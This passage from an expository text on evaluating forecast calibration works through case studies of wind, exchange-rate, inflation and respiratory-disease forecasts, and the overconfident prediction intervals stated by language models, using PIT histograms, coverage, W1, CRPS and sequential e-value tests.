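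Gneiting and colleagues did not calculate W1, but the coverage they published at two levels allows a rough estimate. If the errors are symmetric and the coverage error changes steadily between those levels, W1 is about 0.013 for the autoregressive method and 0.003 or less for the other two. A perfect forecaster would have an average W1 of 0.004 over 5,136 independent forecasts. W1 would therefore have identified only the autoregressive method as miscalibrated, although that method ranked first on 90% coverage.

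The autocorrelations of the PIT values help to explain the hump. For RST they were compatible with a perfect forecaster, but the persistence values were still noticeably correlated two hours apart, which overlap can't explain. For the autoregressive method, the squared distance of the PIT value from ½ was positively correlated for up to five hours, so large errors clustered, and so did small ones. The method's spread changed only slowly as its 40-day training window moved forward, so it was too wide in steady hours and too narrow in gusty ones, like the constant forecast in the earlier example of quiet and volatile hours. These two errors nearly cancelled at the 90% level. A version whose variance followed recent conditions did better.

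Gneiting and colleagues preferred RST. It had the lowest CRPS in each of the seven months. If RST and the autoregressive method were equally good, RST would beat it in all seven with a probability of 1/128. Its 90% intervals were 19% narrower than the autoregressive ones. This is partly because they covered fewer of the outcomes, but if the errors were normal, widening them to the same coverage would still leave them 14% narrower.

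Hourly average wind speeds below 1 m/s almost never occurred, yet the forecasts put some probability on a speed of exactly zero. Replacing the normal distribution cut off at zero with a truncated one, which spreads that probability over positive speeds, gave a small but consistent improvement. All three methods had their worst monthly score, or tied it, in October. The wind may have been harder to predict that month, or the methods may have shared a fault. The record can't be used to tell which, because it doesn't provide the CRPS of an ideal forecaster.

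### Combined forecasts of exchange rates and inflation

Economists often combine several models by averaging their distributions. The average tends to be too wide even if every model is calibrated, because differences between the models' forecasts add to the spread. For example, if two models forecast mean inflation of 2% and 3%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their equal mixture has a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

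Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, examined combined forecasts of the monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar, using data from 1990 to 2020. They applied six tests to the PIT values of one combination, which weights 32 models by their recent performance. Four tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, check the shape of the PIT distribution. The Ljung–Box test checks for correlation between PIT values several periods apart, and the Berkowitz test is sensitive to correlation between neighbouring values.

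The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the forecasts for any currency. The forecasts for six currencies passed at least five of the six tests, and those for the Swiss franc and the pound passed four. The yen forecasts passed only two, failing four of the five other tests. A forecast record can therefore look acceptable on one measure of distance from uniformity and poor on most other tests.

A second combination, Bayesian predictive synthesis, also learns the biases of the individual models. Wu and Griffin compared the two combinations on a shorter window. The published coverage figures are all multiples of 1/222, which implies a window of 222 months and a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The first combination's 90% intervals covered 87.4% to 93.2% of outcomes, depending on the currency, which is consistent with good calibration. The second combination's intervals were 5%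 to 16% wider and covered 91.9% to 96.4%.

For the pound, the second combination's interval covered 96.0% of outcomes, which suggests that it was wide throughout. But it narrowed slowly over the years and barely responded to the turbulence of 2008 and 2009, whereas the first combination's interval widened sharply and then contracted. Average coverage, which differs by only three percentage points between the two, does not show this difference.

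The record for US inflation is worse. Wu and Griffin combined four models to forecast quarterly inflation, with data from 1961 to 2014. The forecasts failed three of the four tests of shape, and few PIT values were above 0.8, so the forecasts were generally too high. After recalibration, they passed all four tests and the Berkowitz test, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance fell from 0.132 to between 0.05 and 0.07. The Ljung–Box test still rejected every version because high PIT values tended to follow high ones, so the forecasts did not use all the information in past errors. Recalibration improved the CRPS by at most 0.003, from 0.159.

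A correction fitted to past quarters also didn't reliably improve later forecasts. Over the longer evaluation period, a fixed type of correction, estimated from all past PIT values, gave the best log score. On a shorter window of 100 quarters, fixed corrections made the log score worse by 0.07 to 0.13, while corrections that gave more weight to recent PIT values mostly had little effect. This suggests that the miscalibration had changed, although short samples make any estimated correction noisy.

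In a simulation by Wu and Griffin, the combined forecast alternated between long periods in which it was too wide and long periods in which it was too narrow, so the pooled PIT histogram looked nearly flat. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected uniformity in all ten runs. Because a fixed correction could adjust only for the average error, it improved the log score by just 0.02 to 0.04 per period, compared with about 0.11 for a correction that followed recent PIT values.

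### Inflation forecasts month by month

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found the same kind of cancellation in real inflation data. They reran nine forecasting models month by month, using only the data up to each month. Their one-month-ahead record contains 470 forecasts for the United States from 1986, 305 for Switzerland from 2000 and 175 for the euro area from late 2010, all ending in April 2025. These are reconstructions rather than forecasts a central bank published at the time. For a published record, the paper cites the Bank of England's inflation charts, which two studies from 2004 found systematically miscalibrated and one from 2005 judged more favourably.

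Grob and colleagues monitored each model with the e-value method of Arnold and colleagues, which evaluates a density at each PIT value and multiplies the results. They estimated that density from the earlier PIT values, so the test adapts to the kind of miscalibration those values show. They treated a product of about 100 as a clear rejection, and compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record.

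One model, a dynamic factor model, summarises about 20 economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month forecasts for the United States look excellent overall. The PIT histogram is approximately flat, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.97. The monthly record is less flattering:

| Period | Shape of the PIT distribution | Fault | Product of e-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Hump | Too wide | Rises to about 10,000 |
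| Early 2000s | U | Too narrow | Falls |
| 2008–09 | U | Too narrow | Rises briefly |
| From 2010 | Close to flat | Little | Falls back |

The hump and the U largely cancelled in the full record. The test's product fell in the early 2000s because the density estimated from the 1990s outcomes was a hump, which is low near 0 and 1, so outcomes in the tails multiplied the product by less than 1. The fall doesn't mean that the forecasts had improved. The test has power only when the current miscalibration resembles the pattern it has already estimated.

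The same model's one-month forecasts for the euro area were well calibrated until 2022, and the product stayed near 1. In 2022 and 2023, during the inflation surge that followed the pandemic, the PIT distribution became U-shaped and the product rose to about 10 million. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole record gave a p-value of 0.815, so it did not detect this miscalibration. Grob and colleagues tried 108 combinations of model, region and horizon, so a few products above 100 could be false alarms, but a product of 10 million could not.

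A pooled summary can miss a crisis because the crisis is a small part of the record. Suppose that forecasts are perfect for 446 of 470 months, but that during a two-year crisis their standard deviation is 41% of the correct value, so the 90% intervals cover half of the outcomes. Coverage over the whole record is 88.0%, only 1.5 standard errors below 90%. W1 is 0.126 in the crisis years, but those years are only 5% of the record, so they contribute 0.006 to the pooled W1. That is less than half the average W1 that a perfect forecaster would get by chance over 470 forecasts.

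The worst models in the study were Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast many economic series jointly. Their intervals were too narrow at most horizons and in most regions. For the United States, the product of their e-values reached between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, rising most sharply in 2008 and 2009, yet the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject their one-month forecasts. Their CRPS was also worse, averaging about 0.25 at one month, compared with 0.19 for the factor model and for a simple autoregressive model. A forecast based on a rolling mean had the opposite problem, with intervals that were too wide. Evidence against it built up in calm years and dropped in the crises of 2008–09 and 2021–23, when large movements in inflation made its errors more like those of a calibrated forecaster.

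Sequential tests aren't always better than pooled ones, so an analyst needs both. For the euro area, another model, a distributional random forest, had a hump-shaped histogram at one month. The pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected uniformity with a p-value of 0.004, but the sequential test's running product rose to 100 early and then was below 1 for most of the record.

Even a clear break in calibration doesn't show what caused it, and a run of misses is weaker evidence of miscalibration when the forecasts look further ahead. Inflation in these records is the change in prices over the previous 12 months. If prices jump unexpectedly in one month, every 12-month-ahead forecast issued in the preceding year misses the jump, so even a perfect forecaster could see 12 consecutive outcomes in the upper tail. With one-month-ahead forecasts, only the one issued just before the jump misses it. A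 perfect forecaster's one-month misses are independent, so the chance of four consecutive outcomes outside the 90% interval, starting in a given month, is 1 in 10,000.

The products for the simple reference models in the euro area also rose sharply over the same months at the end of the record, so methods with very different assumptions forecast the surge poorly. That makes a fault peculiar to the factor model less likely. It doesn't show whether a better forecaster would have widened the intervals in early 2021, because the records include no such forecaster.

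### Respiratory disease in New Zealand

Public health forecasts can have prediction intervals that are too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates forecasts issued in real time for up to 28 days ahead. At 28 days, the 95% intervals covered 99.5% of the data points for cases, 97.7% for hospitalisations and 99.6% for influenza. The 50% intervals also covered more than their nominal share. The study concludes that the model was too conservative, which worsened its CRPS.

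If the errors were normal and correctly centred, coverage of 97.7% would mean the forecasts were about 16% too wide, and coverage of 99.5% would mean they were about 43% too wide. These figures are rough because the many data points from one wave of infections rise and fall together. Coverage of 99.6% over an influenza season shows that the intervals were wide enough for that season, but is weaker evidence about the next.

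Average coverage over the season also obscures a poor forecast near the peak. The influenza forecast issued on 29 June, around the peak, had very wide intervals and somewhat overestimated what followed. The forecast issued a week later predicted the trend better. A hospital planning beds would care more about the 29 June forecast than about most of the others, but it has little effect on the season's coverage, especially since a very wide interval counts as a success whenever it contains the outcome.

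### Intervals stated by language models

Language models can state a prediction interval in words, without a formula or samples behind it. Four recent studies checked such intervals on different kinds of question:

- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models about 1,000 quantities in the news that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the annual silver supply deficit. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier articles.
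- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used 500 order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania.
- *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate statistics about personality, employment and health.
- Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked a DeepSeek model how much a planned change would affect the results of machine-learning experiments. There were 288 forecasts for each version of the prompt, spread over 24 tasks.

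| Study | Stated level | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | About 65% on average |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Ning and colleagues | 80% | 51.4% from a description of the experiment alone |

All the sets of intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so chance can't explain the shortfall even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best result in Qin and Andriushchenko. If the intervals came from normal distributions with the right centre, the standard deviations would be 24% to 47% too small, and W1 would be 0.04 to 0.10.

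The results of Epstein and colleagues show why that translation is unsafe. One of their models, GPT-4o mini, covered 63% of answers with its 90% intervals and 64% with its 99% intervals. A normal forecast that covered 63% at the 90% level only because it was too narrow would cover 84% at the 99% level. The model hardly widened its intervals when asked for more certainty. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its own distribution, so coverage stalls at roughly the size of the slice. The flat coverage could also have a simpler explanation, such as a tendency to give ranges of a typical width. A 99% interval that covers 64% implies a W1 of at least 0.03, whatever the shape of the distribution.

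Wider intervals don't necessarily improve coverage. When Ning and colleagues added a structured explanation of the planned change to the prompt, the intervals became 21% wider but contained 142 of the 288 outcomes instead of 148. That drop is well within chance, but extra width in the right places should have raised coverage noticeably. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* also reports that more reasoning effort widened intervals without significantly changing coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko, however, found that Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% between low and high effort, while GPT-5.1 showed no clear gain.

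Qin and Andriushchenko also split their results by the size of the answer and by the number of rounds of searching before the model answered. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. Splitting by outcome can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. The effect is probably small here, since the questions differ in scale far more than the errors do, but sorting by the model's own median would avoid the problem. Coverage also fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. This split is fair because the number of rounds is fixed before the outcome is known. The models' intervals were therefore much less reliable on questions that were hard for them to research, even though the models did widen them when their estimates were poor.

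Forecasters were asked for a median as well as the two limits. Counting the outcomes below the lower limit, between that limit and the median, between the median and the upper limit, and above the upper limit would give a PIT histogram with four bars of unequal width. This histogram would distinguish intervals that are too narrow from estimates that are systematically too high or too low.

Conformal correction brought coverage close to nominal in the studies that tried it. Epstein and colleagues fitted it on 500 puzzles and tested it on 500 others from the same collection, so the old and new cases were alike. Forecasts of future events may not resemble the ones used to fit a correction, and neither may forecasts from a different model. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so a correction fitted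 to one version may be too large for the next. The outcomes in their study span only five months, which is too short to show whether a single model's calibration drifts as events move further from its training data.
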